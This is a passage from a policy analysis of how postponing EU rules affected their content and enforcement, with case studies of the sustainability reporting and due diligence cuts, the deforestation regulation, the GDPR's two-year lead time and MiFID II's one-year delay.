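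| Reporting law: number of EU companies | About 46,900 | Roughly 3,000 to 4,700 |
| Due diligence law: EU companies covered | Those with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million turnover | Those with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion turnover |
| Due diligence law: number of EU corporate groups | Just under 3,400 | 974 |

The earlier reporting thresholds come from JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*. Accountancy Europe (2025), an accountants' association, counted 46,870 EU companies under the original reporting law. The true number was probably higher, because the count left out companies with fewer than 250 employees that exceeded both financial limits.

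The final number is an estimate. Accountancy Europe counted 3,020 companies under a narrower draft in Parliament, which was limited to those with at least 3,000 employees, so the adopted version must cover more than 3,020. National Law Review's *Edging Closer to CSRD Clarity on Scope* (2025) estimated that 5 to 10% of the companies originally covered would still be covered, and 10% of 46,870 is about 4,700.

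The earlier figure for the due diligence law comes from *CSDDD Datahub reveals law covers fewer than 3,400 EU-based corporate groups*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that campaigns on corporate power. SOMO's later count, in *Updated Datahub shows 1,400 corporate groups covered by weakened CSDDD*, amounts to a 71% reduction. The new thresholds are those the 2024 law had set for the first group of companies to comply, so legislators made the first step of a phase-in the permanent limit.

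They also removed duties for the companies still covered. The due diligence law had required companies to adopt and carry out a climate transition plan in line with the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C goal. Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026) calls the removal of this requirement "a significant development". According to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* (2026), national law rather than EU law now determines when companies are liable for failures, and fines cannot exceed 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

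Independent checking also became weaker. Under the original reporting law, auditors were to start with "limited assurance", a fairly light check, and the Commission was to write standards for the more thorough "reasonable assurance" if it found this feasible. Legislators dropped the second step and gave the Commission nine more months to write standards for the first.

They defended the cuts by arguing that the largest companies have the most influence over supply chains and can best afford the cost. This argument has some force, because SOMO, which criticises the cuts, agrees that the law still covers the largest corporations in the EU economy, including fossil fuel companies. The 71% cut in the number of groups therefore probably means a smaller cut in the harm the law could prevent. The changes still diluted the law on at least three of the six tests: scope, independent checking and enforceability.

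Several of the mechanisms seem to have played a part. The EU adopted the due diligence law shortly before the European elections of June 2024, which moved Parliament to the right. In November 2025 the largest group, the European People's Party, passed Parliament's position on the cuts with votes from parties further right instead of its usual centrist partners. The first postponement also led to a second. Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* explains that the stop-the-clock directive moved the deadline for national due diligence laws from July 2026 to July 2027, and the later directive moved it to July 2028. Companies must now comply from July 2029.

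Early preparation turned out badly for some companies. Listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees had to report first, on the 2024 financial year. Those below the new thresholds will not have to report from 2027, and governments may also exempt them for 2025 and 2026. They paid for reporting systems that the law no longer requires, while companies due to start a year later could have saved that money by waiting.

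### Did the pause cause the cuts?

The obvious reply is that one political decision produced both the pause and the cuts, which the Commission proposed on the same day. The Commission had already decided to reopen the text and wanted a pause while legislators negotiated, so opponents of the laws did not need to exploit a delay granted for other reasons. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) records the Commission's explanation that it had to postpone and simplify the requirements at the same time, since otherwise the process would have taken longer and left companies more uncertain. The Commission cited a worsening economy and Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness.

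Legislators had weakened the due diligence law before anyone postponed it, which is good evidence for this reading. ESG Today's *EU Lawmakers Strike Deal to Cut Sustainability Reporting, Due Diligence Laws* notes that the law's threshold was originally going to be 500 employees, until last-minute changes in 2024 raised it to 1,000.

Starting on time did not protect the rule for the companies that had to report first. The stop-the-clock directive did not postpone their duties, but legislators still removed many of these companies from the law.

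The same Ombudsman inquiry also covered a law on farm subsidies. After farmers' protests in early 2024, the Commission proposed relaxing environmental conditions that farmers already had to meet. Parliament and the Council adopted the changes within two months. Legislators can evidently weaken a rule quickly even after it has started to apply.

A common cause does not fully explain the size of the sustainability cuts. By Accountancy Europe's count, the reporting law would still have covered 11,676 EU companies under the Commission's proposal. Parliament and the Council kept at most about 40% of those companies in scope. After the pause was in place, they also raised the due diligence law's employee and turnover thresholds, which the Commission had not proposed.

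The pause plausibly made the deeper cuts easier. Lawmakers might have made the same changes without it, since the second bill was open in any case. But thousands of large companies would then have had to publish their first reports in 2026, while the negotiations were finishing. Negotiators might have settled for something closer to the Commission's version to finish sooner. More companies would also have paid for reporting systems and wanted their competitors to need them too.

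The time pressure that critics of delay would welcome also did some damage here. Because the start dates were close, the Commission treated its proposals as urgent and skipped the impact assessment and the usual public consultation. The complainants said it invited very few civil society representatives to its meetings compared with business representatives. The European Ombudsman concluded in *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals* (2025) that the shortcomings in this and two other cases amounted to maladministration. Companies did not need to outlast other groups here, because the Commission consulted quickly and mostly heard from business.

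### The deforestation regulation

The EU's deforestation regulation is a better test in one respect, because its first postponement changed only the dates. The regulation, adopted in 2023, covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya, wood and many products made from them. Companies may sell these in the EU only if the goods do not come from recently deforested land. To show this, they check their supply chains and file a "due diligence statement" in a central database.

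The main duties were to start on 30 December 2024. That autumn the Commission proposed postponing them by a year, and Parliament voted to use the bill to create a category of "no risk" countries with lighter duties. The Council refused and Parliament gave way. Reopening the law led to no cuts that time, but the result was different a year later.

By then the database was working, but the Commission expected far more traffic than it had planned for. In October 2025 it proposed keeping the date for large and medium-sized companies and simplifying some duties, which some governments considered insufficient, according to Agence Europe's *Anti-‘imported deforestation’ regulation* (2025). The Commission had also offered those companies a grace period. Linklaters' *EU changes to deforestation regulation reach the finish line* reports that Parliament and the Council replaced the grace period with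 another year's postponement for everyone.

European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2650* (2025) also changed the duties:

- Companies that resell goods, or make products from goods already covered by a statement, no longer file statements or check that their suppliers did the required research. Only the first such company in the chain must keep the statement's reference number. Larger ones must still investigate if they receive well-founded warnings about a product.
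- Small farmers and foresters in low-risk countries file one simplified declaration instead of repeated statements. They may give a postal address instead of the coordinates of their land.

Other parts of the law remain in place. The company that first puts the goods on the EU market must show that they are deforestation-free. Each year, national authorities must check at least 1% of companies for goods from low-risk countries, 3% for standard-risk countries and 9% for high-risk ones. The maximum fine must be at least 4% of a company's annual turnover in the EU.

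This weakened the rules less than the changes to the sustainability laws did, and it was partly a response to the technical problem. If fewer companies filed statements, the database would have less traffic to handle. A bigger database might have solved the same problem without changing the companies' duties, but legislators also wanted to reduce paperwork for its own sake.

The five mechanisms leave out that postponing a rule can delay improvements to it as well as the protection it gives. In this case, the original law required the Commission to study whether to extend the rules, for example to other types of land. Legislators removed this requirement and moved the general review of the law to June 2030. Their reason was that nobody could assess an extension without evidence of how the law worked in practice, and there was none because they had postponed the law.

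They also ordered a "simplification review" for April 2026, eight months before the new start date. ESG Today's *EU Countries Vote to Delay Supply Chain Deforestation Law for Another Year* pointed out that this left the law open to further cuts before it applied.

The review turned out fairly mild. As PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes simplification review of EU Deforestation Regulation* reports, the Commission kept the December date and issued new guidance on companies' most common questions. It proposed adding soluble coffee and some palm oil products to the law, and removing leather and retreaded tyres. It estimated that all the simplifications since 2023, including those in the review, would cut companies' annual compliance costs by about 75% compared with the original law.

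Cutting costs by 75% does not necessarily cut protection by the same amount. The public loses little if resellers would only have refiled information that the importer had already given, but more if their checks would have caught importers who lied. Authorities will have evidence on this only after the law starts to apply.

The Commission also reported that companies had already increased their investment in traceability. This is some evidence against the prediction that postponements stop companies from preparing, although it does not show how much they would have invested if the first date had stayed in place.

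By September 2026 exporters had stopped expecting a third postponement of the EU deforestation law. Condon (2026) reported in *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone* that a briefing for Australian exporters seemed to have removed any doubt about the start. On 30 October, Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) still gave the start date as 30 December 2026, two years later than the legislature first intended. Most of the smallest companies have until 30 June 2027.

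### Evidence that would separate the two readings

If delay itself weakens rules, rules should lose requirements even when legislators postpone them for technical reasons and nobody has yet proposed cuts. If the same political cause leads to both delays and cuts, rules postponed for technical reasons should mostly keep their requirements, and rules that started on time should lose just as much when they lose political support. The deforestation regulation is consistent with both explanations. It lost duties a year after a postponement that changed only the dates, but by then the Commission was also simplifying many other laws. The medical device rules, which were extended repeatedly, are another case for comparison.

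Dated negotiating papers would help more. In the sustainability case, they could show whether the governments that supported a 5,000-employee threshold in June 2025 already wanted it in February. If so, the pause did not create the demand, though it may have made the demand easier to satisfy. If those governments raised their demands after April, researchers could look for what changed in between, including who had met with them. Records of lobbying meetings would show whether business groups kept attending during the pause while public-interest groups stopped.

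Testing whether delay discourages preparation would require evidence from companies. A survey could ask the same companies about their spending and their expected start date before and after each postponement. It would need to separate companies that stopped preparing because they expected another delay from those that stopped because they expected the law to exempt them. In the sustainability case, most companies that expected to be exempt were right.

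## A lead time that was kept: the GDPR

The GDPR covers almost everyone who handles personal data in the EU, from hospitals to advertising networks. Legislators gave companies two years to prepare and never moved the deadline, although most of the official guidance did not exist when the two years began.

### Four years of drafting

The Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012 to replace a 1995 directive. Parliament and the Council took more than four years to agree on it, and companies lobbied hard throughout. In March 2013 Agence Europe reported 3,133 amendments in Parliament's lead committee, which postponed its vote. Jan Philipp Albrecht, the Green member who steered the law through Parliament, later put the number at 4,000, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014).

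According to Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, the companies were winning until June 2013. Albrecht told *Le Monde* that companies had written more than 80% of the amendments that outsiders suggested, and he feared that Parliament would weaken existing law. Days later, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which described how US intelligence collected data from Google, Facebook and other companies. Rossi counted articles in leading newspapers of the five largest member states and found that attention to internet privacy tripled. The committee approved a strict text that October with one vote against, and Parliament adopted it in March 2014 with 621 votes in favour.

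The table below shows how one provision, the maximum fine, changed from the Commission's proposal to Parliament's position to the adopted law. The first two figures come from the Council's record, and the adopted figure comes from the law firm Bird & Bird. The last two columns calculate the maximum fine for two invented companies.

| Stage | Maximum fine for a company | Turnover of €10 million | Turnover of €10 billion |
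|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, 2012 | 2% of worldwide turnover | €200,000 | €200 million |
| Parliament's position, 2014 | €100 million or 5%, whichever is higher | €100 million | €500 million |
| Law as adopted, 2016 | €20 million or 4%, whichever is higher | €20 million | €400 million |

The Council's 2015 position had kept the Commission's 2%, so the final percentage was closer to Parliament's. But Parliament also loosened the same article by letting authorities order regular audits instead of imposing the fines that the Commission's draft generally required for listed breaches.

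Other provisions got weaker. The Commission proposed requiring "explicit" consent, but the adopted law usually requires only "unambiguous" consent, though explicit consent is still required for sensitive data such as health records. The Commission also proposed that companies report data breaches to the authority within 24 hours where feasible, and the adopted law extended this to 72. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, noted in 2013 that some of Parliament's own amendments helped business. EDRi had campaigned for the law, but its *The four year battle for the protection of your data* calls the final version "far from perfect".

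If Rossi is right, a delay saved the stricter text, because the committee would probably have approved a weaker one in the spring of 2013. The large number of amendments was one reason it didn't vote then. The delay helped by luck, and Rossi cannot show how the earlier vote would have gone. Still, his account is evidence against the idea that a long contest always favours business. It fits the narrower claim that business does best while few people are watching.

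Drafting time also differs from a postponement. Before 2016 there was no adopted duty to weaken, and everyone involved expected the text to change.

### Guidance during the two years

The GDPR entered into force in May 2016, but its last article set 25 May 2018 as the date of application (GDPR.eu, *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*). National data protection authorities used the interval to write guidelines together through a committee called the Article 29 Working Party. The committee published each guideline as a draft for comment and then revised it.

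| Subject | First version | Final version | Time left before the duties applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection officers, who oversee compliance inside an organisation | 13 December 2016 | 5 April 2017 | 13 months |
| Impact assessments, which companies must write before high-risk uses of data | 4 April 2017 | 4 October 2017 | 7 months |
| Notification of data breaches | 3 October 2017 | 6 February 2018 | 15 weeks |
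| Consent | 28 November 2017 | 10 April 2018 | 45 days |

A company redesigning its consent forms thus had a draft for almost six months and the final text for about six weeks. Website owners had as much reason to complain as the chief executives who wrote about the AI Act in 2025, since a wrong guess about the rules could mean asking millions of customers for consent again. The drafts reduced this problem because a company could start from the November text and correct its forms in April.

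Many authorities were not ready either. Of the 24 that answered a Reuters survey in May 2018, 17 lacked the money they needed or would initially lack the legal powers, in some cases because national parliaments had not yet passed the necessary laws.

### When organisations prepared

Surveys from that spring suggest that roughly half of companies expected to be late. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, surveyed about 1,000 companies in the United States and Europe for the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, and found that 52% expected to comply by the deadline and 40% only afterwards. These are companies' own estimates, and managers may use "compliant" to mean anything from having a new privacy policy to having fully reviewed the company's databases.

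Websites provide harder evidence because anyone can check when they changed. In *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018) scanned the 500 most visited websites in each of the 28 member states, 6,759 in all after removing duplicates. They ran twelve scans between December 2017 and October 2018 and used the Internet Archive to recover older versions of privacy policies. Half of the websites updated their policies in the month before 25 May 2018. More than 60% had changed nothing in 2016 or 2017, and 15% made no update between the law's adoption and its start.

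Other visible changes were also concentrated around the deadline. The share of websites with a privacy policy rose from 79.6% in January to 84.5% after the deadline, and the share with a cookie notice rose from 46.1% to 62.1%. From June to November, each share grew by only about one percentage point. The largest gains came where compliance had been poorest. In Latvia, the share of popular sites with a privacy policy rose from 60% to 76%.

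The websites hardly changed what they did with people's data. They used an average of 3.5 outside tracking services in January, and Degeling and colleagues found no significant difference after the deadline. Only 37 sites began to ask for explicit consent before tracking visitors. The average privacy policy grew from 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,603 in May 2018, although the GDPR requires concise explanations.

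The study probably overstates how late companies began preparing. A firm can spend a year sorting out its databases and publish its new policy on the last day, and a scan of its website would detect only the new policy. The figures for 2016 and 2017 also rest on a much smaller set of archived pages. But a firm that had tested its consent form against the guidelines would normally have changed its tracking as well, and very few sites did.

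### Enforcement

On the day the GDPR began to apply, the privacy group noyb filed complaints against Google and three services owned by Facebook (now Meta). It argued that they forced users to consent by refusing service to anyone who declined. How each complaint progressed depended mostly on which country's regulator handled it.

France's authority could handle the Google case alone because no Google office in the EU then took the relevant decisions. It fined Google €50 million in January 2019, after eight months. The Facebook case went to Ireland, where the company has its European headquarters. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in that country leads a cross-border case and shows its draft decision to the others, which may object. The Irish authority at first proposed a fine of at most €36 million. The other authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Board, in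 which they all sit, overruled the draft. In January 2023, after more than four and a half years, Ireland fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and another €180 million over Instagram.

Many cases stalled in the same way. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that Ireland had yet to resolve 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to it. Lawmakers chose the one-stop shop while drafting the law, and in the 2014 debate the Commission's vice-president, Viviane Reding, praised it as a benefit for business. More time before the start date would not obviously have helped, because officials learned how slowly the system worked by using it.

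The Commission did not propose procedural rules to fix the handling of cross-border cases until 2023, and Parliament's civil liberties committee backed standard deadlines for complaints in February 2024, as Agence Europe's *GDPR* reports. Parliament gave its final approval on 21 October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Personal data protection*. The new regulation gives authorities 15 months for an ordinary investigation and up to 12 more for the most complex ones. It applies from April 2027, almost nine years after the GDPR began to apply.

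### The proposals to rewrite the law

The GDPR started to apply on time, but seven and a half years later, in November 2025, the Commission proposed to amend it in the Digital Omnibus, the package that also contained the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the amendments as technical ones that would preserve the same standard of protection.

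At least one of the proposed changes was more than technical. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, on which every duty in the law depends. Records with codes in place of names would no longer have counted as personal data for a company that had no realistic way to match the codes to the names. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities gave the package conditional support but firmly opposed some of the changes, according to the legal news site Lexgo. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* quotes Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the EU's data protection supervisor, warning that the new definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

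National governments sided with the authorities on this point. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a first compromise had removed several of the most dangerous changes by March, though EDRi still wanted the whole proposal rejected. The position governments agreed on 21 October, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition and adds rules on replacing names with codes.

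The Council's text is looser on AI. Companies could train models on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" in doing so, though people could object. Companies could also use sensitive data, with safeguards. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council also rejected the one proposal that civil society groups had welcomed, a single browser setting that would tell every website whether the user accepts tracking. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. German officials complained, among other things, that the Commission had not assessed the effects in advance.

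Critics on the other side think the Council has done too little. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects that an earlier version left more interpretation to the regulators whose strict readings, in its view, had made the reform necessary.

As of December 2026 none of these amendments is law. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate with the Council. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy rules. noyb's *Ranking* grades them. By its count, amendments from the European People's Party, Parliament's largest group, would reduce protection the most, while those from the Social Democrats, the Left and the Greens would on balance increase it. The grades are a campaign group's judgement, but the number of amendments suggests that the dispute is far from settled.

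The Council refused to redefine personal data, but on the sustainability laws governments went further than the Commission had proposed. One plausible reason is that the GDPR had gained defenders over seven years of operation, including organisations that specialise in bringing complaints and a board of regulators that had handled many cases. The comparison is loose because the two subjects divide governments differently and Parliament could still restore the narrower definition.

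### The six tests

Legislators did not change the GDPR's duties between adoption and application, so the lead time itself diluted nothing.

| Test | During the lead time, 2016 to 2018 | Since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Unchanged | The Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data, which the Council rejected |
| Precision | Better, through the guidelines | Better again, through decided cases and further guidelines |
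| Bindingness | Unchanged | The Council's text would confirm that companies can train AI without consent under some conditions |
| Independent checking | Unchanged: companies mostly assess their own risks | Authorities and complainants examine some companies after the fact |
| Timing of disclosure | Unchanged: 72 hours for most data breaches | The Commission proposed 96 hours, and only for high-risk breaches |
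| Enforceability | Stronger powers on paper, but many authorities short of money | Large fines, slow cross-border cases, deadlines for investigations from 2027 |

The only clear gain from the two years was greater precision, which supporters of a postponement say they want from a delay. Regulators achieved it without changing the date or text of the law.

### Whether the fixed date made the difference

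Two kinds of evidence suggest that the deadline prompted the work. Websites changed in the weeks before it and nearly stopped changing afterwards. Before the deadline, regulators also finished all four sets of guidelines that companies most needed, the last with 45 days to spare. They took much longer over work without a deadline. By May 2018 they had said when an authority should fine a company, but the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2022), on how large the fine should be, appeared in draft four years later. Part of that delay was reasonable, because regulators could learn from real cases in the meantime.

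The failure of a companion law on electronic privacy supports the same conclusion. The Commission proposed the law in 2017 and wanted it to apply from the same day as the GDPR, but Parliament and the Council never agreed on a text, and the Commission gave up on it in 2025. Because the intended start date had never become law, nothing happened when it arrived. Cookies still fall under a directive from 2002.

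This evidence can't separate the effect of the fixed date from that of the threat of fines of up to 4% of turnover, which began on the same date. A fixed date without penalties might have led to much less preparation. The last-minute rush also suggests that companies may have wasted much of the two years. If so, a third year would mostly have moved the rush to May 2019, much as the peak in US drug approvals moved when Congress changed the deadline.

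The GDPR deadline changed what companies published more than what they did. A deadline can make a company post a privacy policy, because anyone can see on the first day if it is missing. Companies kept tracking people because stopping would have cost money and an authority might take years to object.

### How far the comparison reaches

The 1995 data protection directive stayed in force until the day the GDPR replaced it. Reding called the directive's level of protection her "absolute red line" during the drafting, and people kept that protection while companies prepared, so the wait did relatively little harm. The EU had no earlier law on testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, so delaying the duty to test them would have left no comparable rule in force.

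Companies also knew how to do most of what the GDPR required. Appointing a data protection officer or deleting old customer records takes effort but no research. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, must assess whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or evade its developer's control, and researchers are still working out how to test for either. Guidance on those tests is therefore harder to finish by a fixed date.

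In one respect, late guidance matters less for frontier models than it did under the GDPR, because the AI Office can meet the few frontier developers individually. The GDPR applied to millions of organisations, many of them with no lawyer.

Outsiders can also see many breaches of the GDPR. The lawyers at noyb could read a consent screen on 25 May 2018 and file a complaint the same day. A chatbot's answers would not have shown them whether its developer had tested it properly, because the company holds that evidence. A fixed date for a frontier safety duty therefore achieves less than a fixed date did for privacy policies, unless an authority or an independent tester can see the company's tests from that date.

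## One postponement for technical reasons: MiFID II

Regulators finished the GDPR's main guidelines before the law began to apply. MiFID II, a law on financial markets, needed new computer systems as well as guidance. When regulators realised the systems would be late, the EU postponed the law's start from 3 January 2017 to 3 January 2018, and did not postpone it again.

MiFID II consists of a directive and a regulation that the EU adopted in 2014, after the financial crisis. It moves more trading onto regulated platforms and extends the duty to publish prices and trades from shares to bonds and derivatives. It restricts "dark" trading, in which buyers and sellers of shares don't show their prices in advance. It also limits the position one trader can hold in commodity derivatives (contracts tied to the price of goods such as wheat or oil) and sets duties for firms that advise investors.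 An older law, MiFID I, regulated some of the same activities and stayed in force until MiFID II applied.

### The systems that would not be ready

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, drafts many of the law's detailed rules (regulatory technical standards). These become binding law once the Commission adopts them, unlike the harmonised standards under the AI Act. Legislators expected the work to be hard, so they set a lead time of 30 months instead of the usual 18 to 24.

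That was too short. As ESMA's chair, Steven Maijoor (2015), in *Implementation timeline for MIFID/MiFIR*, warned the Commission on 2 October, the problem mainly affected four things:

- reference data, which describe every traded instrument in a common format;
- the system through which firms report their transactions to the authorities;
- the parts of the price-transparency rules that depend on reference data;
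- reports on who holds which positions in commodity derivatives.

Much of the law depended on these systems. Without reference data, an authority could not say exactly which instruments the law covered. Without position reports, it could set a limit on wheat contracts but would have little chance of noticing when a trader exceeded it.

ESMA had to collect data on about 15 million instruments from about 300 trading venues, according to EUbusiness (2016). Markets Media put the cost of the central data hub at about €6 million, plus €1 million a year for maintenance, so money was probably not the main obstacle. Programmers needed final standards, which were not expected before March 2016, and that would have left less than nine months to build, test and launch everything. National Law Review's *ESMA publishes MiFID II delay analysis* (2015) quotes ESMA's conclusion that the project was "already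 past the point of no return".

The Commission was partly responsible for the delay. ESMA submitted its drafts on 28 September 2015, and in *Your letter dated 14 March 2016* (2016) it reminded the Commission that a decision on the bond standard had been due from the Commission by the end of December.

ESMA saw three ways to gain time. Legislators could change the date in the law, the Commission could put a later date in the technical standards, or national regulators could agree among themselves to start late. ESMA preferred changing the law because that gave the most legal certainty. A later date in the standards alone would have left a period when authorities might not have been able to enforce some key provisions.

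### One date for the whole law

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) acknowledged that most of the investor-protection rules did not depend on the missing data. The Commission considered postponing only the parts that did, but decided against it because firms would have had to reorganise in stages, officials would have had to work out which articles could take effect, and everyone would have needed temporary rules in the meantime.

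Those costs are real, but the choice made investors wait a year for protections that could have started on time. By the break-even calculation, a rule with a ten-year life must become about 11% better to justify a one-year wait. The market rules could easily pass that test, since authorities could not have applied most of them without data. The investor-protection rules gained much less from the wait. The Commission made no separate impact assessment, so it did not estimate what investors would lose.

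According to FIA (2015), a derivatives industry association, Parliament accepted the delay on the condition that the Commission adopt the outstanding rules as soon as possible and report regularly on progress.

The Commission promised that its proposal "does not alter MiFID II on substance", but Parliament and the Council made some substantive changes before adopting the two amending acts on 23 June 2016. *Regulation (EU) 2016/1033* exempted securities financing, such as lending shares against collateral, from the transparency rules. It also excused trading venues from publishing some "package orders", in which a trader buys several linked instruments at a single price. *Directive (EU) 2016/1034* widened an exemption for non-financial companies that trade to reduce their own business risks, as an airline does when it fixes its fuel price.

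Markus Ferber, Parliament's lead negotiator, said in *Vote on MiFID II (“Quick Fix”)* that Parliament "took the opportunity to amend certain other aspects of MiFID II" that had "proven to be problematic", although nobody had yet applied them. Critics of delay predict this kind of reopening, but here it did little damage. Investors would have learned little from published package prices, which are a poor guide to the value of each part, or from published share loans, which do not help the market set the share's price.

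### What was finished by January 2018

ESMA had estimated that it could finish the systems by January 2018 if the standards were settled by June 2016, but some were not. The Commission adopted the bond standard in July 2016 and the position-limit standard in December. The position-limit standard, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/591* (European Commission, 2017), appeared in the Official Journal on 31 March 2017, nine months before the new start date. Under the original timetable, ESMA had expected a gap of almost the same length and called it too short for the most complex systems. The Commission therefore used up nearly all the extra year finalising this standard, although programmers could start from the December version.

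The new date nevertheless held. Deloitte's *ESMA rules out further delay on MIFID II implementation* (2017) reports that ESMA publicly rejected a second postponement. ESMA's *MiFID II ITC FAQ* scheduled the first assessments of individual bonds for 1 December 2017 and the interim calculations for shares for 6 December, so firms had about a month to load them before the law began to apply. The main reporting systems were running by then.

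MiFID II required every company that traded through an investment firm to have a legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that authorities use to identify who is behind a trade. Many clients still had no code in December 2017, so ESMA let firms trade for them for six months, provided the firms first collected the documents needed to apply for a code on the client's behalf.

The caps on dark trading also started late. They limit dark trading in a share to 4% of all EU trading in that share on any one venue and 8% across all venues, measured over twelve months. ESMA's *Q&A on MiFID II and MiFIR transparency topics* (2016) gave 3 January 2018 as the date for the first figures, but the venues' data were too incomplete, and ESMA published the figures in March. Both gaps were small compared with the systems that worked, and ESMA closed them without asking legislators to move the date again.

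### Three standards sent back

In April 2016, the Commission asked for changes to three of ESMA's 28 draft standards. These three covered bond transparency, commodity position limits and an exemption for companies that trade commodity derivatives as a sideline.

The bond standard became much weaker, at least at first. Venues must publish prices in advance only for bonds that count as "liquid", meaning they trade often enough. On systems where dealers quote prices on request, larger orders can also get a waiver. The table compares ESMA's draft with the version in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 14.7.2016* (2016).

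| | ESMA's draft, September 2015 | Adopted text, July 2016 | Later steps planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily trades for a bond to count as liquid | 2 | 15 | 10, then 7, then 2 |
| Share of trades that an order must exceed in size to get the waiver | 60% | 30% | 40%, then 50%, then 60% |

A bond that trades five times a day and meets the other criteria would have counted as liquid under the draft, but under the adopted text it would not count as liquid until the last step.

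ESMA (2016) accepted a gradual start but wanted each step to follow automatically unless its yearly review found serious harm. The Commission insisted on a favourable review and a new technical standard before every step. ESMA warned that this could lead to "no meaningful improvement of transparency" for many instruments.

The warning was largely right about the first years. According to FESE (2021), the association of European exchanges, only 0.2% of bonds counted as liquid in the third quarter of 2019. The threshold of 15 trades is not the only reason for this low figure, because a bond must also trade on at least 80% of days and reach an average of €100,000 a day. ESMA's automatic schedule would have reached the original thresholds after about four years. In MiFID II's fourth year, ESMA was still analysing whether to move to the next step (*MiFID II/MiFIR Annual Report 2021*, 2021).

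The argument for caution was respectable. A dealer who buys a large block of bonds from a pension fund needs time to resell it. If competitors can see the price at once, they can trade against the dealer, so he will offer the pension fund less to protect himself. Fund managers, who are supposed to benefit from transparency, backed the Commission's request in The Investment Association's *Treatment of newly issued corporate bonds in the liquidity calibration* (2016). That argument supports starting low, but it doesn't explain why each later step needed a new legal act.

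Position limits on food became stricter. ESMA's *RTS 21* (2015) set a standard limit of 25% of the supply available for delivery, which national authorities could adjust to between 5% and 35%. For heavily traded food contracts, the final text lowered the standard limit to 20% and the lowest limit authorities could set to 2.5%, but kept the highest at 35%. If a million tonnes of wheat are available, one trader could by default hold contracts for 200,000 tonnes instead of 250,000, and an authority worried about speculation could cut this to 25,000 instead of 50,000.

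The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.12.2016* (2016) allowed limits of up to 40%, or temporarily 50%, for new and thinly traded contracts. The Commission presented the 40% limit as a new cap, but Green members of Parliament saw it as extra leniency.

Some members thought the food limits were still far too loose. According to Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work, the Social Democrats moved to reject the standard, pointing out that 25% was the maximum in the United States rather than the starting point. The motion failed on a tied vote of 339 to 339.

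The exemption for companies that trade as a sideline probably became easier to qualify for. ESMA had proposed to measure how much a company traded. The Commission asked for an alternative test based on how much of its capital the company used for trading. This test helps companies that own expensive power stations or pipelines, because trading uses only a small share of their capital. ESMA objected that such a test "has significant drawbacks", but the Commission adopted one.

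### Whether the delay caused the softening

The dates of the documents suggest that the postponement did not create the demand for weaker standards. Industry associations asked for the capital test in July 2015, almost three months before Maijoor's letter, in Deutsches Aktieninstitut's *Joint association proposal for adjustment of ESMA approach* (2015). The Commission could also have sent the three standards back under the original timetable, because its power to do so did not depend on the postponement.

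The extra year may still have made it easier to use the power. With a start in January 2017, every month spent arguing with ESMA would have left one less month to build systems, and the Commission might have accepted more of the drafts as they stood. But the extra year may also have helped bring about the stricter food limits. CMS's *Expected one year delay to the implementation of MiFID II and MiFIR* (2015) reports that Parliament had complained about all three standards in November 2015, so people who wanted tougher rules also had more time to press their case.

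### The later reversals

In 2021, more than three years after MiFID II began to apply, legislators loosened it again through a "quick fix" that restricted position limits to agricultural contracts and other critical or significant ones. ESMA records that the stated purpose was to help the economy recover from the COVID-19 pandemic. The change seems to have been partly a response to outside pressure, but experience with the limits also played a part. In 2020, after the limits had applied for two years, ESMA had itself recommended concentrating them on the most important contracts, partly because they were hampering new contracts.

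The loosening of the research rule has weaker support. Banks used to include company research in the trading commissions they charged fund managers, and the fund's investors paid for both. MiFID II made managers pay for research separately. The 2021 amendment let them combine the payments again for research on companies worth less than €1 billion. The stated reason was that small companies were losing coverage. In 2024 legislators removed the size limit.

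Yifeng Guo and Lira Mota tested the effect of the original rule in *Should Information Be Sold Separately?* (2021). They found that fewer analysts covered each company after 2018, but the drop was concentrated among large companies, which already had many analysts. Forecasts became more accurate, partly because less accurate analysts left. Fang, Hope and colleagues (2020) also found fewer analysts and more informative research. These results cast doubt on the reason given for the 2021 change. They don't rule out harm to particular small companies, since a company with a single analyst loses all its coverage when that person leaves. Still, legislators seem to have given more weight to industry complaints than to the available evidence.

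We can learn little about the postponement from either reversal. Legislators made both after the rules had applied for years, and applying the rules from January 2017 would hardly have prevented either one.

### Why this delay worked

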